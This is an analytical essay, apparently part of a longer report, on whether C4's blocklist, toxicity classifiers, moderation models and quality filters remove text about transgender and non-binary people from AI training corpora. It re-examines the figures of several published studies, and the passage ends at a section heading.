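The version that Google used has just over 400 entries. A copy on GitHub, *swearWords.json*, has 341 and appears to be an early version, so C4's list may differ from it in places. The GitHub copy has no separate entries for "transgender", "non-binary", "lesbian" or "gay". It does include two slurs for transgender people, "tranny" and "shemale", which are also common search terms for pornography.

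Many of its other entries are ordinary words for the body or for sex, such as "penis", "vagina", "genitals", "intercourse" and "sex". The version that Google used also had "sex". Some entries single out gay people. The list has "gay sex" but no heterosexual equivalent, and it has "yaoi", a Japanese name for romances between men, which are a staple of fan fiction.

The program that applies the list matches whole words only. The code accompanying Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for C4* requires a character other than a letter on each side of a listed word. A hyphen meets that condition, which has large consequences for a list that includes "sex":

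| Text in the middle of a sentence | Does the program remove the page? |
|---|---|
| "sex assigned at birth" | Yes |
| "same-sex marriage" | Yes |
| "XX chromosomes" | Yes, if C4's version kept the early entry "xx" |
| "sexual orientation" | No |
| "transsexual" or "intersex" | No |
| "came out as transgender in 2015" | No |

Pages that explain what "transgender" means often mention the sex a person was assigned at birth, and C4 excludes pages that contain the word "sex". The same filter can also remove clinical advice on surgery and reports on laws against sex discrimination. A short news item about a transgender musician will usually stay in.

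The rule doesn't obviously favour hostile writing. Writers who reject the idea that transgender women are women tend to say "biological sex" or "single-sex spaces", so the rule removes many of their pages from C4 as well, but Orr notes that *The Washington Post* found text in C4 from sites associated with anti-transgender views.

*The Washington Post* also counted more than 72,000 instances of "swastika" in C4, although that word is on the list. The matching rule probably explains many of these. It misses the plural "swastikas", because a letter follows the listed word, and it seems to miss a listed word at the start of a line, because no character comes before it. A page whose only use of "sex" is at the start of a paragraph would therefore stay in the corpus.

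### How much the list removes

Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, rebuilt C4 in three versions and published all of them:

| Version | Documents | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| English pages before cleaning | 1.1 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Every rule except the blocklist | 395 million | 198 billion |
| Every rule | 365 million | 156 billion |

The blocklist removed about 30 million documents (7.6% of the documents) and 42 billion tokens (21% of the tokens). The share of tokens was higher because the removed documents averaged about 1,400 tokens, compared with 430 for those that stayed. The other rules together removed far more text, but they mostly don't depend on what a page is about.

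Long documents are more likely to be removed because each word is another chance of a match. If one word in 10,000 were on the list and listed words were scattered at random, the program would remove about 4% of 400-word pages, 33% of 4,000-word pages and 98% of 40,000-word stories. These figures are only a rough guide, since real words cluster by topic. Still, C4 would probably have kept few of the longer stories from Archive of Our Own, the fan fiction site where gender minorities write so much, even if the crawler had collected them all. Many stories on the site also contain sex scenes, which the list was meant to catch.

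### What the removed documents were about

Dodge and colleagues took a random sample of 100,000 documents that the blocklist had removed and sorted them by vocabulary into 50 clusters. They described each document by its words, giving more weight to those that were frequent in that document but rare in the others. They then used k-means, which divides documents into a fixed number of clusters so that each document is as close as possible to the average of its own cluster.

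Sixteen of the clusters, containing 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others covered medicine, science, law, politics, religion, gaming and infant care.

Some of the clusters in the other 69% consisted of hate speech, which the list was also meant to remove. Cluster labels are also approximate, so a medical cluster may contain some pornography and a sexual cluster some health advice. Still, the clusters show that the list removed large amounts of text on subjects that nobody had set out to exclude. The paper doesn't report a cluster about gender minorities, but with 50 clusters for the whole web, text on such a small topic could easily be divided among clusters about other topics.

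### Scoring the identity terms

To find out which groups the list affected most, Dodge and colleagues searched for 22 patterns, each covering variants of a term for gender, sexual orientation, race or religion. They scored each pattern by pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much more often two things occur together than they would if they were unrelated:

PMI = log [P(term and removed) ÷ (P(term) × P(removed))]

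Suppose the list removes 80 of a corpus's 1,000 documents, including 20 of the 50 that mention lesbians. The probability that a document both mentions lesbians and gets removed is 0.02. If the two were unrelated, it would be 0.05 × 0.08 = 0.004. The ratio of these probabilities is 5, and the PMI is its natural logarithm, about 1.6. Dividing the removal rate for documents that mention lesbians (40%) by the rate for all documents (8%) gives the same ratio. If the list had removed only four of the 50, the ratio would be 1 and the PMI zero. If it had removed two, the PMI would be about −0.7.

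The paper presents the real scores as a bar chart without printed values. In order, they were:

| Rank | Term, starting with the strongest association with removal |
|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | lesbian, gay, heterosexual, homosexual, bisexual |
| 6 | Latina or Latino |
| 7 | male |
| 8 | non-binary |
| 9 | female |
| 10 | trans or transgender |
| 11 | woman |
| 12 to 22 | Asian, Caucasian, man, Muslim, Jewish, African American, black, Christian, straight, white, European |

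The five highest-ranked terms all describe sexual orientation, and Dodge and colleagues' conclusion is about those terms. "Non-binary" and "transgender" rank in the middle, among ordinary words for men and women. "Heterosexual" ranks above both "homosexual" and "bisexual", which suggests that the list mainly removes discussion of sexuality, regardless of orientation. Pornography sites label videos "lesbian", "gay" or "Latina", which probably accounts for some of the other high scores.

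The chart's axis runs from 0 to 2.5, so apparently no term scored much below zero. Even documents that mention Christians or Europeans seem to have had at least roughly the average risk of removal. Document length is a likely reason, since longer documents are more likely to contain any given identity term and to contain a banned word. A fairer test would compare documents about transgender people with other documents of the same length.

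Some of the patterns also match unrelated text. The pattern for transgender people matches "trans" by itself, so it probably includes pages about trans fats. The pattern for non-binary people includes papers on error-correcting codes. A blocklist of sexual terms would seldom remove either kind of page, so the true scores for documents about gender minorities are probably higher than the published ones. The study also had no pattern for "transsexual", "genderqueer" or "cisgender", which could have scored higher or lower.

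The paper doesn't give the base of its logarithm, so the scores can't be converted into removal rates. If the logarithm is natural, a score of 1 would mean that the list removed about 21% of the documents with that term, compared with 7.6% of all documents, and the share of documents in C4 that contain the term would fall by about 14%. If the base is 2, the list would have removed about 15% of the documents with that term, and their share would fall by about 8%. Either loss would matter but would leave most of the text in place.

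### How the finding grew

Many people cite the study as proof that C4's blocklist removes text about LGBTQ people in general. This broad wording started in the paper's introduction, which mentions "text discussing LGBTQ+ identities", but the results and discussion limit the claim to sexual orientation. Orr repeats the broad version, writing that C4 disproportionately excludes inoffensive content about "LGBT+ people".

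Bender and colleagues had predicted something similar in *Stochastic Parrots*, published a month before the first version of the study. They argued that the list would weaken the influence of online spaces built by and for LGBTQ people, and gave "twink" as an example of a listed word. That word usually refers to a young gay man, so it shows how the list can affect gay men's forums but has little bearing on transgender or non-binary people.

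The list removed documents containing "transgender" or "non-binary" at a higher rate than average, which reduced those words' share of the corpus. It removed documents containing "male" or "female" at similar rates. Citing the result as evidence of discrimination against gender minorities therefore requires explaining why the four words have such similar scores.

### Fifty documents at a time

A removal rate doesn't show whether the removals were mistakes. Dodge and colleagues read a random sample of 50 removed documents and found that 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. The sample was probably 50 for each word, since 22% and 36% of 50 are whole numbers (11 and 18). With samples that small, the true shares could be roughly 13% to 35% for "lesbian" and 24% to 50% for "gay".

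Critics of blocklists can point out that these error rates are high, since a spam filter that was wrong about a third of the messages it deleted would soon be replaced. Several of the documents were about same-sex marriage or dating, and the lost text included legislative debates on marriage, according to the paper.

But 78% of the removed documents mentioning "lesbian" and 64% of those mentioning "gay" were offensive or sexual. Someone who wants to keep pornography out of a training corpus could reasonably accept some losses, especially if the alternative is to have people read millions of pages. Keeping the pornography can also harm the groups concerned. If a model learned the word "lesbian" mainly from pornographic video titles, it would misrepresent lesbians, and the same is true of "tranny" and transgender women.

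The critics' best reply is that there are options between removing every page that contains a listed word and removing none. The one-word rule removes both a medical page that uses "sex" four times in 2,000 words and a pornographic page with sixty listed words in 300.

Dodge and colleagues did not repeat the reading for documents that mention "transgender" or "non-binary". A 2026 audit retested the list alongside toxicity classifiers. The error rate could well be higher for text about gender minorities than for "lesbian", because plain explanations of what it means to be transgender so often contain the word "sex". It could also be lower if pornography makes up more of the text. Reading a hundred documents from the published versions of C4 would largely settle whether the rate is higher or lower.

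### Text by a group, as opposed to text about it

According to the paper's abstract, the blocklist disproportionately removes text "from and about minority individuals". The evidence that it disproportionately removes text written by minorities concerns race. Dodge and colleagues considered it infeasible and ethically questionable to identify individual authors, so they used a model trained on 60 million tweets to estimate which variety of English each document was written in. The list removed 42% of documents classified as African American English and 32% of those classified as Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% for White-aligned English.

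A later study, *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025), raises doubts about what the classifier was detecting. It repeated the comparison and found that the classifier labelled 0.11% of documents as African American Language without the blocklist and 0.07% with it. The number of labelled documents fell by 37%, from about 447,000 to 281,000. Three native speakers then read some of these documents. Among those the classifier had labelled with at least 90% confidence, the readers found identifiable features of African American Language in only 23%. Many of the rest were lists of search terms and rappers' names.

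Gender minorities don't share a variety of English, so a classifier can't identify their writing by dialect. A classifier trained on posts by transgender people would probably learn to detect the topic of gender instead, and so miss posts on other subjects, such as a transgender engineer's writing about databases. Nobody has measured how much writing by gender minorities C4's list of banned words removed.

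The list could affect writing by gender minorities in particular, because some transgender people use "tranny" for themselves, and a personal blog about transition is likely to mention bodies and sex. Dodge and colleagues make a similar point about a racial slur that many Black speakers have reclaimed. It is unknown how often gender minorities use such words in their writing, most of which is presumably about other things.

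### What happened to the list afterwards

Dodge and colleagues recommended that developers stop using blocklists on web text. Anyone can download C4 without the blocklist, but the blocklisted version has had more influence. Google trained T5 and the Switch Transformer on the blocklisted version, and Orr reports that it supplied 12.5% of the training text for LaMDA, a later Google model. Deas and colleagues' 2025 table of corpora gives T5 as an example of a model trained on C4 and lists none for the version without the blocklist.

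The list also affected T5's vocabulary. The model's developers built it partly from the English text in C4, which contained almost no instances of "sex", so T5 splits that word into two tokens, "s" and "ex".

Some later corpora include C4. Deas and colleagues examined 12 open corpora and identified several that contained it before further filtering. The C4 portion of such a corpus lacks the pages the list removed, even if the corpus's own developers never used a blocklist. The corpus as a whole may lack fewer of them, because a page missing from C4 can still enter through another crawl.

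Developers have also reused C4's other rules separately. NVIDIA's *filters.heuristic_filter*, part of the documentation for a toolkit that prepares training text, credits C4 for a rule that discards documents in which more than 30% of sentences end in an ellipsis. It also adapts C4's treatment of boilerplate such as privacy notices. A developer who reports using "C4 filters" may therefore have applied the blocklist or only rules unrelated to offensive words.

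Dropping a blocklist doesn't guarantee that a corpus will contain more text from minorities. Of the corpora that Deas and colleagues studied, FineWeb-Edu, which selects educational pages, had the smallest share of African American Language, at 0.0009%, or about one eightieth of C4's share.

Shutterstock's original list no longer has a maintainer, according to *LDNOOBW V2*, an unofficial successor that combines it with many other profanity lists. The new version has more than 50,000 words in 75 languages, and its compilers say native speakers still need to check it. Under C4's rule, which removes a whole document if it contains one listed word, a list that long could remove much more of the web than the original did. The developers of most of the leading models of 2026 disclose too little about their training text for outsiders to tell whether they used this list, another one or none.

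## Do toxicity classifiers remove text about gender minorities?

Instead of using a blocklist, developers can use a toxicity classifier, a model that scores how hateful, obscene or abusive a text is, and delete texts that score above a cut-off. These classifiers have often labelled harmless writing by gender minorities as abusive, especially when the writers use slurs for themselves. There is much less evidence that they have made text about gender minorities scarcer in training data. In a June 2026 audit, the classifier used for the Dolma corpus flagged mentions of transgender people slightly less often than mentions of cisgender people, although the audit's percentages are hard to interpret.

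### How a classifier produces a score

In *Dolma*, Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024) trained two classifiers, one for hate and one for sexual and similar material, on online comments that human raters had labelled as toxic or harmless for Jigsaw, a Google unit that works on online abuse. Both classifiers use fastText, a simple method that turns each word into a list of numbers, averages the lists over a sentence and calculates a score between 0 and 1 from the average. Training adjusts the numbers until toxic comments tend to score near 1 and harmless ones near 0. The team then ran both classifiers on every sentence in its web crawl and deleted those that scored above a threshold.

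The classifiers removed between 5.5% and 7.3% of the text at a threshold of 0.4, and between 29.1% and 34.9% at 0.0004. Small test models generally did better with the stricter threshold, but the team chose 0.4 because it needed the tokens. Most sentences score very close to 0 or 1. If the word "transgender" raises a harmless sentence's score from 0.0001 to 0.01, the sentence is kept at 0.4 but removed at 0.0004, so a slight bias can matter much more when a developer uses a strict threshold.

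Some developers remove a fixed share of documents instead of every document above a fixed toxicity score. *Apertus* (2025), the technical report on an open Swiss language model, describes discarding the 5% of documents with the highest toxicity scores in each of nine languages. Whether a document is removed therefore depends on how its score ranks against those of other documents in its language.

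### Why words for identity raise the score

A toxicity classifier learns from whatever distinguishes toxic comments from harmless ones. Suppose 10% of all comments in a training set are toxic, but 40% of those containing "transgender" are, because people who insult transgender people use the word. Most comments containing the word are still harmless, but the word is evidence of toxicity, so a simple classifier will raise a comment's score whenever it appears. The effect is strongest in short sentences, which have few other words to offset it.

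Dixon, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, showed that this kind of imbalance in training data can bias a classifier. In slides about Jigsaw's work, hosted by the conference organiser Data Council, the sentence "Being transgender is independent of sexual orientation" scored 0.52 and an announcement of a gay and lesbian film festival scored 0.82. Dolma's threshold would have removed both if its classifier had given them the same scores. To reduce the bias, Jigsaw added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles, which it assumed were harmless, to 127,820 training comments. The training data then contained the identity words in ordinary prose as well as in insults.

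*Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019) compares an early version of Perspective, Jigsaw's public toxicity-scoring service, with a later version that used this remedy. Both were tested on 77,000 artificial sentences built around 50 identity terms, half of them plainly toxic and half plainly harmless. The early version too often ranked harmless sentences containing "gay", "lesbian" or "homosexual" above toxic sentences about other groups, and did the same to a lesser extent with "transgender" and "heterosexual". The later version was less biased, but some of the problem remained.

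Extra training text can't correct wrong labels. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022) compared how LGBTQ raters and a control group labelled the same comments. One comment described homosexuality and "transgender sex" as deviations from normal human behaviour. All the LGBTQ raters called it toxic, and none of the control group did. Another comment expressed "the same fear for the gay members of my family". 80% of the control group called it toxic, and none of the LGBTQ raters did. These are extreme cases, but a classifier trained on the control group's labels for comments like these would keep the hostile comment and delete the sympathetic one.

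### Slurs that people use for themselves

Slurs are a harder problem, because most of the labelled examples that contain them are probably insults. Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues studied how classifiers treat slurs that gender minorities have reclaimed (*Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, 2024). They started with 3 million tweets by about 3,000 people whose profiles listed non-binary pronouns, and picked out tweets that seemed to use a slur without hostility. They made 109 templates by replacing the slur with a blank, then filled each template with eight slurs in turn, including "tranny", "shemale", "queer" and "dyke".

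Six transgender or non-binary annotators, two per post, judged each post twice, once as if a member of the group had written it and once as if an outsider had. They considered 15.5% of the posts harmful if written by a member and 82.4% harmful if written by an outsider. Part of that gap follows from the instructions, which listed eleven kinds of harm but applied nine of them only to outsiders.

Dorn and colleagues then tested two toxicity classifiers, Perspective and Detoxify, and three language models. On the 464 posts whose wording made it clear that the author belonged to the group, none of the five got an F1 score above 0.24, where a perfect score is 1. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged posts that are harmful, with recall, the share of harmful posts that the model flags.

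The F1 of 0.24 is low partly because few of these posts were harmful. The published recall figures are all consistent with just 15 harmful posts out of 464, and with so few, even a moderate number of false alarms makes precision low. The published figures imply that Perspective flagged a little under a fifth of the harmless posts and Detoxify about half. Detoxify's error rate is inflated because the researchers chose the original tweets from those that Detoxify rated highly toxic. The study is good evidence that classifiers misread reclaimed slurs, but it can't show how often they flag the ordinary writing of transgender and non-binary people.

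Two of the language models did better when the researchers told them that the author belonged to the group and gave them worked examples. Across all the posts, F1 for authors from the group rose to 0.47 for GPT-3.5 and 0.53 for Llama 2. Developers filtering a web crawl could rarely do this, because they seldom know who wrote a page.

Google is retiring Perspective, and platforms are turning to language models for moderation. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested eight such models on 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs, none specific to transgender people. The models' agreement with annotators from the communities the slurs target was close to chance. One model, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful. Adding an exception for reclaimed language to the policy of another, ShieldGemma, made it more lenient towards both reclaimed and hostile uses, but no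 better at distinguishing them. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

Most writing by gender minorities contains no slurs, and the results for queer slang more generally are milder. *SLAyiNG* (Veloso, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2025) collected 3,405 harmless examples of such slang, mostly from Reddit. Dolma's classifier flagged 7.8% of them at a threshold of 0.5, close to the 5.5% to 7.3% of general web text that Dolma's filters removed, though the thresholds and kinds of text differ. A version of HateBERT, the abuse detector trained on banned Reddit forums, flagged 31.2%.

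Dolma's classifier flags harmless slang less often partly because it flags less text overall. In a separate test on 790 examples, half of them harmful, it caught 29% of the harmful ones, while HateBERT caught 80%. A developer who switched to HateBERT would delete far more abuse of queer people and also far more of their harmless conversation.

Veloso and colleagues also checked whether a model trained on Dolma was worse at predicting text with the slang terms that Dolma's classifier rates most toxic. They found no significant relationship. If the toxicity filter had been the main reason the model predicted queer slang poorly, they would probably have found one.

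### Detoxified models

Developers can also try to make a model less toxic after pretraining. The widely cited paper *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) tested four methods for doing this on GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. All four relied on online comments that people had labelled as toxic or harmless. The simplest was to continue training the model on the harmless comments. Another, PPLM, adjusts the model's internal state as it generates text to lower a toxicity classifier's score.

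Xu and colleagues measured the damage by perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 20 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. PPLM raised GPT-2's perplexity to 2.1 times its original level on harmless tweets in White-aligned English, but to 4.3 times on harmless ones that mentioned minority identities. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the labelled comments. Raters misjudge unfamiliar dialects as toxic, and many of the toxic comments are about minorities, so the methods steer the model away from minority dialects and mentions of minorities as well as from abuse.

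This is indirect evidence about gender minorities. The researchers found the identity tweets by searching for 26 words, of which only "transgender", "transgenders", "trans" and "non-binary" refer to gender minorities. The others include "gay", "Muslim" and "Mexican", and the paper gives no separate results for each group. The methods also leave the pretraining corpus unchanged, so a model can become worse at handling the word "transgender" even if no text containing it was removed.

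### The 2026 audit

In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence, because they ran real pretraining filters on web text. They searched 102,727 English documents from Common Crawl's August 2024 snapshot for sentences that mentioned people of different genders, by matching words for gender identities and linking people's names to their Wikidata entries. This gave them 47,031 sentences that they could classify as mentioning transgender or cisgender people.

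They tested four filters that developers or researchers have used on training text. Two are word lists: the sexual-word list that Google used for C4, and a list of mostly racist and misogynist slurs from a database called Hatebase. The other two are Dolma's classifier and HateBERT. They also tested three moderation models, which screen what users ask a chatbot and what it answers. The table shows the percentage of sentences that each system flagged:

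| System | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women | Non-binary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual-word list | 48.5 | 76.8 | 47.3 | 61.4 | 66.9 |
| Hatebase list | 5.7 | 3.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 5.4 |
| Dolma's classifier | 23.0 | 20.5 | 23.5 | 25.5 | 18.6 |
| HateBERT | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Llama Guard 3 (moderation) | 21.5 | 38.1 | 19.4 | 30.1 | 18.9 |
| MD-Judge (moderation) | 33.0 | 48.1 | 31.3 | 43.3 | 23.8 |
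| Qwen3Guard (moderation) | 43.6 | 68.3 | 42.1 | 56.5 | 52.9 |

Among the pretraining filters, all of the excess flagging of transgender mentions relative to cisgender ones came from the sexual-word list. Dolma's classifier and the Hatebase list flagged transgender mentions a little less often than cisgender ones, and HateBERT flagged almost nothing. Stranisci and colleagues conclude that all the filters and moderation models over-flag marginalised groups, including transgender people, but their own table contradicts the claim about transgender people.

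HateBERT's result is weak evidence for or against removal. It flagged 0.1% of web text in this audit, but the version that Veloso and colleagues tested flagged 31% of harmless slang, so the low rate is probably due more to the version or threshold used in this audit than to HateBERT in general.

The three moderation models flagged transgender mentions about 1.5 to 1.8 times as often as cisgender ones. Their results also agreed much more with the sexual-word list than with the other filters, which suggests that sexual content explains part of the difference. The moderation models can make a chatbot refuse to discuss transgender people, but they remove text from a corpus only if a developer uses them to clean it.

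The paper's text and table conflict on non-binary people. According to the text, all three moderation models were more sensitive to mentions of women, non-binary people and people questioning their gender than to mentions of men. The rates given for those three groups are 30% to 32% for Llama Guard and 43% to 58% for MD-Judge. But in the table, both models flagged mentions of non-binary people less often than mentions of men. The ranges in the text match the table's figures for women and questioning people, so they probably leave out the non-binary row by mistake. If the table is right, only Qwen3Guard flagged mentions of non-binary people more often than mentions of men.

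### What the percentages are percentages of

The rates in the table can't be shares of all web text, because a filter that deleted half of all sentences about cisgender people would be useless. Stranisci and Hardmeier tested seven filters on the same Common Crawl snapshot in a companion benchmark and found that the sexual-word list removed only 1.6% to 4.2% of mentions of named people.

Stranisci and colleagues say they calculated the rates on a set of 72,659 sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged. That would explain the high rates, but it doesn't fit the table. Every sentence in such a set counts toward at least one filter's rate, so the four rates for any group must add up to at least 100%. For transgender mentions they add up to 100.9%, which is possible. For cisgender mentions they add up to only 77.3%, so at least 22.7% of those sentences got past all four filters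 and should not have been in the set.

Other numbers in the paper are also inconsistent. The 72,659 flagged sentences and a second set of 257,210 unflagged sentences should total 329,869, but the paper gives 308,308. It also gives 72,659 as the number of documents the flagged sentences came from. These may be errors in the write-up rather than in the analysis, but they leave the denominator uncertain.

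If the rates do describe sentences that some filter had already flagged, they can be higher for one group even though the filter removes less of that group's text. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| | Cisgender mentions | Transgender mentions |
|---|---|---|
| All sentences | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Sentences that any filter flagged | 4,000 | 200 |
| Sentences that the word list flagged | 2,000 | 150 |
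| Word list's share of flagged sentences | 50% | 75% |
| Word list's share of all sentences | 2.0% | 1.5% |

The filters flagged 4% of cisgender mentions but only 2% of transgender ones, so the figure in the last row, which determines what happens to the corpus, is higher for cisgender mentions. The fourth row, read alone, would give the opposite impression, that the word list affected transgender people much more.

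At the audit's rates, the word list would remove a smaller share of transgender mentions than of cisgender mentions only if the filters as a group flagged transgender mentions less than 63% as often (48.5 ÷ 76.8). This is possible but seems unlikely, since Dodge and colleagues found that C4's list removed documents containing "trans" or "transgender" at a higher rate than average.

The same uncertainty affects the more reassuring figures. Dolma's classifier could remove a larger share of transgender mentions than cisgender ones, even though it flagged only 20.5% of the transgender sentences caught by any filter, compared with 23.0% of the cisgender ones. This would happen if the filters as a group flagged transgender mentions at least 1.13 times as often as cisgender ones. The word list could hide such an effect, because each extra sentence that only the list flags enlarges the flagged set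 and lowers the other filters' percentages. The audit therefore provides no evidence that Dolma's classifier treats transgender people worse, but it doesn't rule this out. Publishing the number of transgender and cisgender sentences before any filtering would show whether it does.

The two groups of sentences probably also differ in topic. People seldom write "cisgender", so most of the cisgender mentions are presumably sentences about people whom Wikidata lists simply as men or women, such as politicians and actors. A sentence that contains "transgender" is more likely to be about gender or sex, and therefore more likely to include a word on the list.

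Repeated text may also distort these rates. The sexual-word list flagged 99.3% of the sentences that mentioned Central America, which can't be typical of writing about the region. A few pornographic or escort sites that repeat the same phrases could produce such a figure. They could also inflate the rate for transgender people, because pornographic sites use "trans" as a label. The audit's confidence intervals are calculated as if every sentence were independent, so they don't account for this repetition.

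### Would people keep the flagged text?

Two linguistics students interning on the project read 500 of the sentences and decided whether they would remove each one. They would have kept 88.5% of those flagged by a filter and 91.3% of those flagged by a moderation model. One sentence they would have kept describes a film character, a drag queen apparently based on the transgender activist Sylvia Rivera.

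The 88.5% can't be read as an estimate of how often filters are wrong, because Stranisci and colleagues deliberately included extra sentences on which the filters and moderation models disagreed. A filter is more likely to be mistaken when other systems disagree with it. For example, if the students would keep 95% of disputed sentences and 50% of undisputed ones, they would keep 86% of a sample in which 80% of the sentences were disputed. But they would keep only 68% of all flagged sentences if 40% of those were disputed.

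The students also had to weigh the harm of keeping a text against the harm of removing it, which is different from judging whether it is toxic. They sometimes favoured keeping advertisements for escorts, reasoning that removing them could make sex workers less visible. A developer that wants no such advertisements in its corpus would consider those removals correct. The students agreed with each other on 85% of the sentences, which is only moderate agreement after correcting for chance (a kappa of 0.46, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

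The paper doesn't break down their decisions by group, so it is unknown whether they would have kept a larger share of the flagged sentences about transgender people than of the other flagged sentences. Evidence of that difference would be needed to show that the filtering was unfair.

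## Do quality filters and outlier removal remove text about gender minorities?

Developers use quality filters to keep web pages that resemble a chosen reference, such as Wikipedia, and these filters remove far more text than blocklists or toxicity classifiers do. Nobody seems to have measured how they affect text about gender minorities. The claim that developers discard such text as "outliers" comes from a small survey about possible harms. The closest measurement concerns picture captions. The best comparison of text filters covers only men and women, and the quality filters it tested removed more mentions of men than of women.

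### Where the outlier claim comes from

In 2021 Dev and colleagues asked 19 non-binary people how language technology might harm them. According to their summary of the answers, non-binary data may be "discarded as 'outliers'" and left out of training samples. They list this under "sample size disparities", one of three barriers to including non-binary people. The other two are that the available text is scarce and often negative, and that the people who label data may not recognise non-binary identities.

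The respondents were describing a risk. Dev and colleagues didn't ask them to examine a corpus and didn't test a filter. All 19 respondents were familiar with AI, but for some that could mean a university course, books or social media rather than work on training data. All but two were white, and none was Black, Indigenous or Latinx. Dev and colleagues present the survey as the first of a series, meant mainly to test the questions.

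The word "outlier" fits a table of survey answers better than a pretraining corpus. An analyst with 2,000 responses may drop the six people who ticked "other" because six is too few to analyse. Some respondents seem to have had tabular data in mind, since other answers in the same part of the survey mentioned that non-binary identities may not be available as labels and that development teams like to simplify their variables. A pretraining corpus has no column for gender, so nobody can drop people from it in this way. For the claim to hold there, a filter would have to remove gender minorities' text for another reason, such as unusual words or an unusual style.

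### The filter for GPT-3

OpenAI trained a classifier to distinguish text it trusted (Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit) from unfiltered Common Crawl. The classifier gives every word a weight and turns the sum of a page's weights into a score between 0 and 1. Words that are more common in the trusted text than in unfiltered Common Crawl tend to raise the score.

By that logic, the word "transgender" could raise a page's quality score. In *ROBBIE*'s counts, the word is more common in documents linked from Reddit than it is in Common Crawl, and less common in Wikipedia than in Common Crawl. A classifier that uses Reddit-linked pages as its reference would probably give the word a positive weight, and one that uses only Wikipedia might give it a negative weight. This is a guess about the weight of one word, and a page's score also depends on its other words.

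OpenAI didn't simply delete every page below a certain score. For each page, its program drew a random number from a Pareto distribution, which produces mostly small numbers and a few large ones, and kept the page if the number was greater than 1 minus the score. With the setting that Brown and colleagues reported, this works out as:

probability of keeping a page = (2 − score)⁻⁹

| Score | Chance of keeping the page |
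|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% |
| 0.2 | 0.5% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% |
| 0.8 | 19% |
| 0.9 | 42% |
| 1 | 100% |

Brown and colleagues added the random element so that some pages unlike the trusted text would get through. OpenAI's allowance for these outliers was small, since a page with a score of 0 had one chance in 512 of being kept. Slight differences in score mattered a great deal near the top of the scale, where a drop from 0.90 to 0.85 cut a page's chance of being kept from 42% to 28%.

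Very few pages score that high. *AboutMe* applied a copy of this classifier to millions of websites, and about nine-tenths of the pages scored below 0.2. Under OpenAI's rule, each of those pages would have had less than a 1 in 200 chance of being kept. OpenAI started with 45 terabytes of compressed text from Common Crawl and kept 570 gigabytes, a little over 1%. The filter treats almost the whole web as outliers, including most pages about ordinary subjects such as furniture and insurance. It must also have removed most of the crawl's text about transgender people, but that would lower that text's share of the corpus only if other text was kept more often.

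### Perplexity cut-offs

More recent filters work in several ways. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes small classifiers, large language models that rate pages against a written definition of quality, and filters that use perplexity. Xu and colleagues used perplexity to measure how badly GPT-2 predicted a text. The formula is:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

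Here N is the number of tokens in the text, and pᵢ is the probability the model assigned to token i based on the tokens before it. CCNet, a well-known filter of this kind, uses a simple model, trained on Wikipedia, that predicts each token from the previous four. Developers who use CCNet typically keep either the third or the two-thirds of pages with the lowest perplexity.

Neopronouns should raise perplexity under a model trained on Wikipedia, where they almost never appear as pronouns. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 1 in 500 to every ordinary word and 1 in 500,000 to "xe" and "xyr". The sentence "She said that she would bring her notes" has a perplexity of 500. In "Xe said that xe would bring xyr notes", three of the eight words are 1,000 times less likely, so the perplexity is 500 × 1,000^(3/8), or about 6,670.

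The effect is much smaller on a full page. Ten neopronouns in 500 words raise the perplexity from 500 to 500 × 1,000^(10/500), or about 574. They also make the next few words harder to predict, because the context now contains an unfamiliar word. If the four words after each neopronoun each became three times less likely, the perplexity would be about 627.

Real web pages vary far more than that. In *AboutMe*'s sample, a tenth of pages had a perplexity below 268 and another tenth were above 2,226. A filter with a cut-off at 2,226 would remove the single sentence with neopronouns but keep the 500-word page. It would also remove a page if neopronouns raised its perplexity from 2,000 to 2,296. A perplexity filter could plausibly delete short profiles and forum replies that use neopronouns, while most longer pages that use them would pass or fail for other reasons. The probabilities in this example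 are invented, so measuring the size of the effect would require running a real filter on such pages.

Most text about gender minorities contains only common pronouns, which a filter of this kind has little reason to penalise.

### Odd pages and distant pages

Some filters remove statistical outliers. DeepMind's rules for its Gopher model discard pages with fewer than 50 or more than 100,000 words, and pages whose average word is shorter than three characters or longer than ten. A page must also contain at least two of eight common words, such as "the" and "with". In *AboutMe*'s sample, 20% of pages failed the length rule, 13% failed a rule against repetition and 10% failed the common-word rule.

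None of these rules depends on what a page says about gender, but they could still affect some kinds of writing more than others. A 40-word profile that gives someone's name, pronouns and job fails the length rule. A long story on Archive of Our Own, which C4's blocklist would very likely have removed, passes the length rule if it has fewer than 100,000 words.

Embedding-based pruning is probably closer to what people imagine as outlier removal. A model gives each document an embedding, a list of numbers similar to those GloVe gives to words. A program then groups the documents into clusters and measures how far each one is from the centre of its cluster. Deleting the most distant documents could remove pages about rare subjects or in rare styles, especially if there are too few to form their own cluster.

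The best-known methods that use embeddings to prune training text remove redundant or typical documents rather than outliers. SemDeDup, a method from researchers at Meta, deletes documents that are nearly identical in meaning. It would delete most of forty copies of a news agency story about a transgender athlete but keep a unique personal essay. D4, which builds on SemDeDup, also deletes the documents closest to the centre of each cluster of similar documents, so unusual ones make up more of what is left. If text about gender minorities is unusual, these methods would tend to increase its share. Nobody seems to have checked this, and commercial developers may prune their data differently.

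### Tests of text filters on other groups

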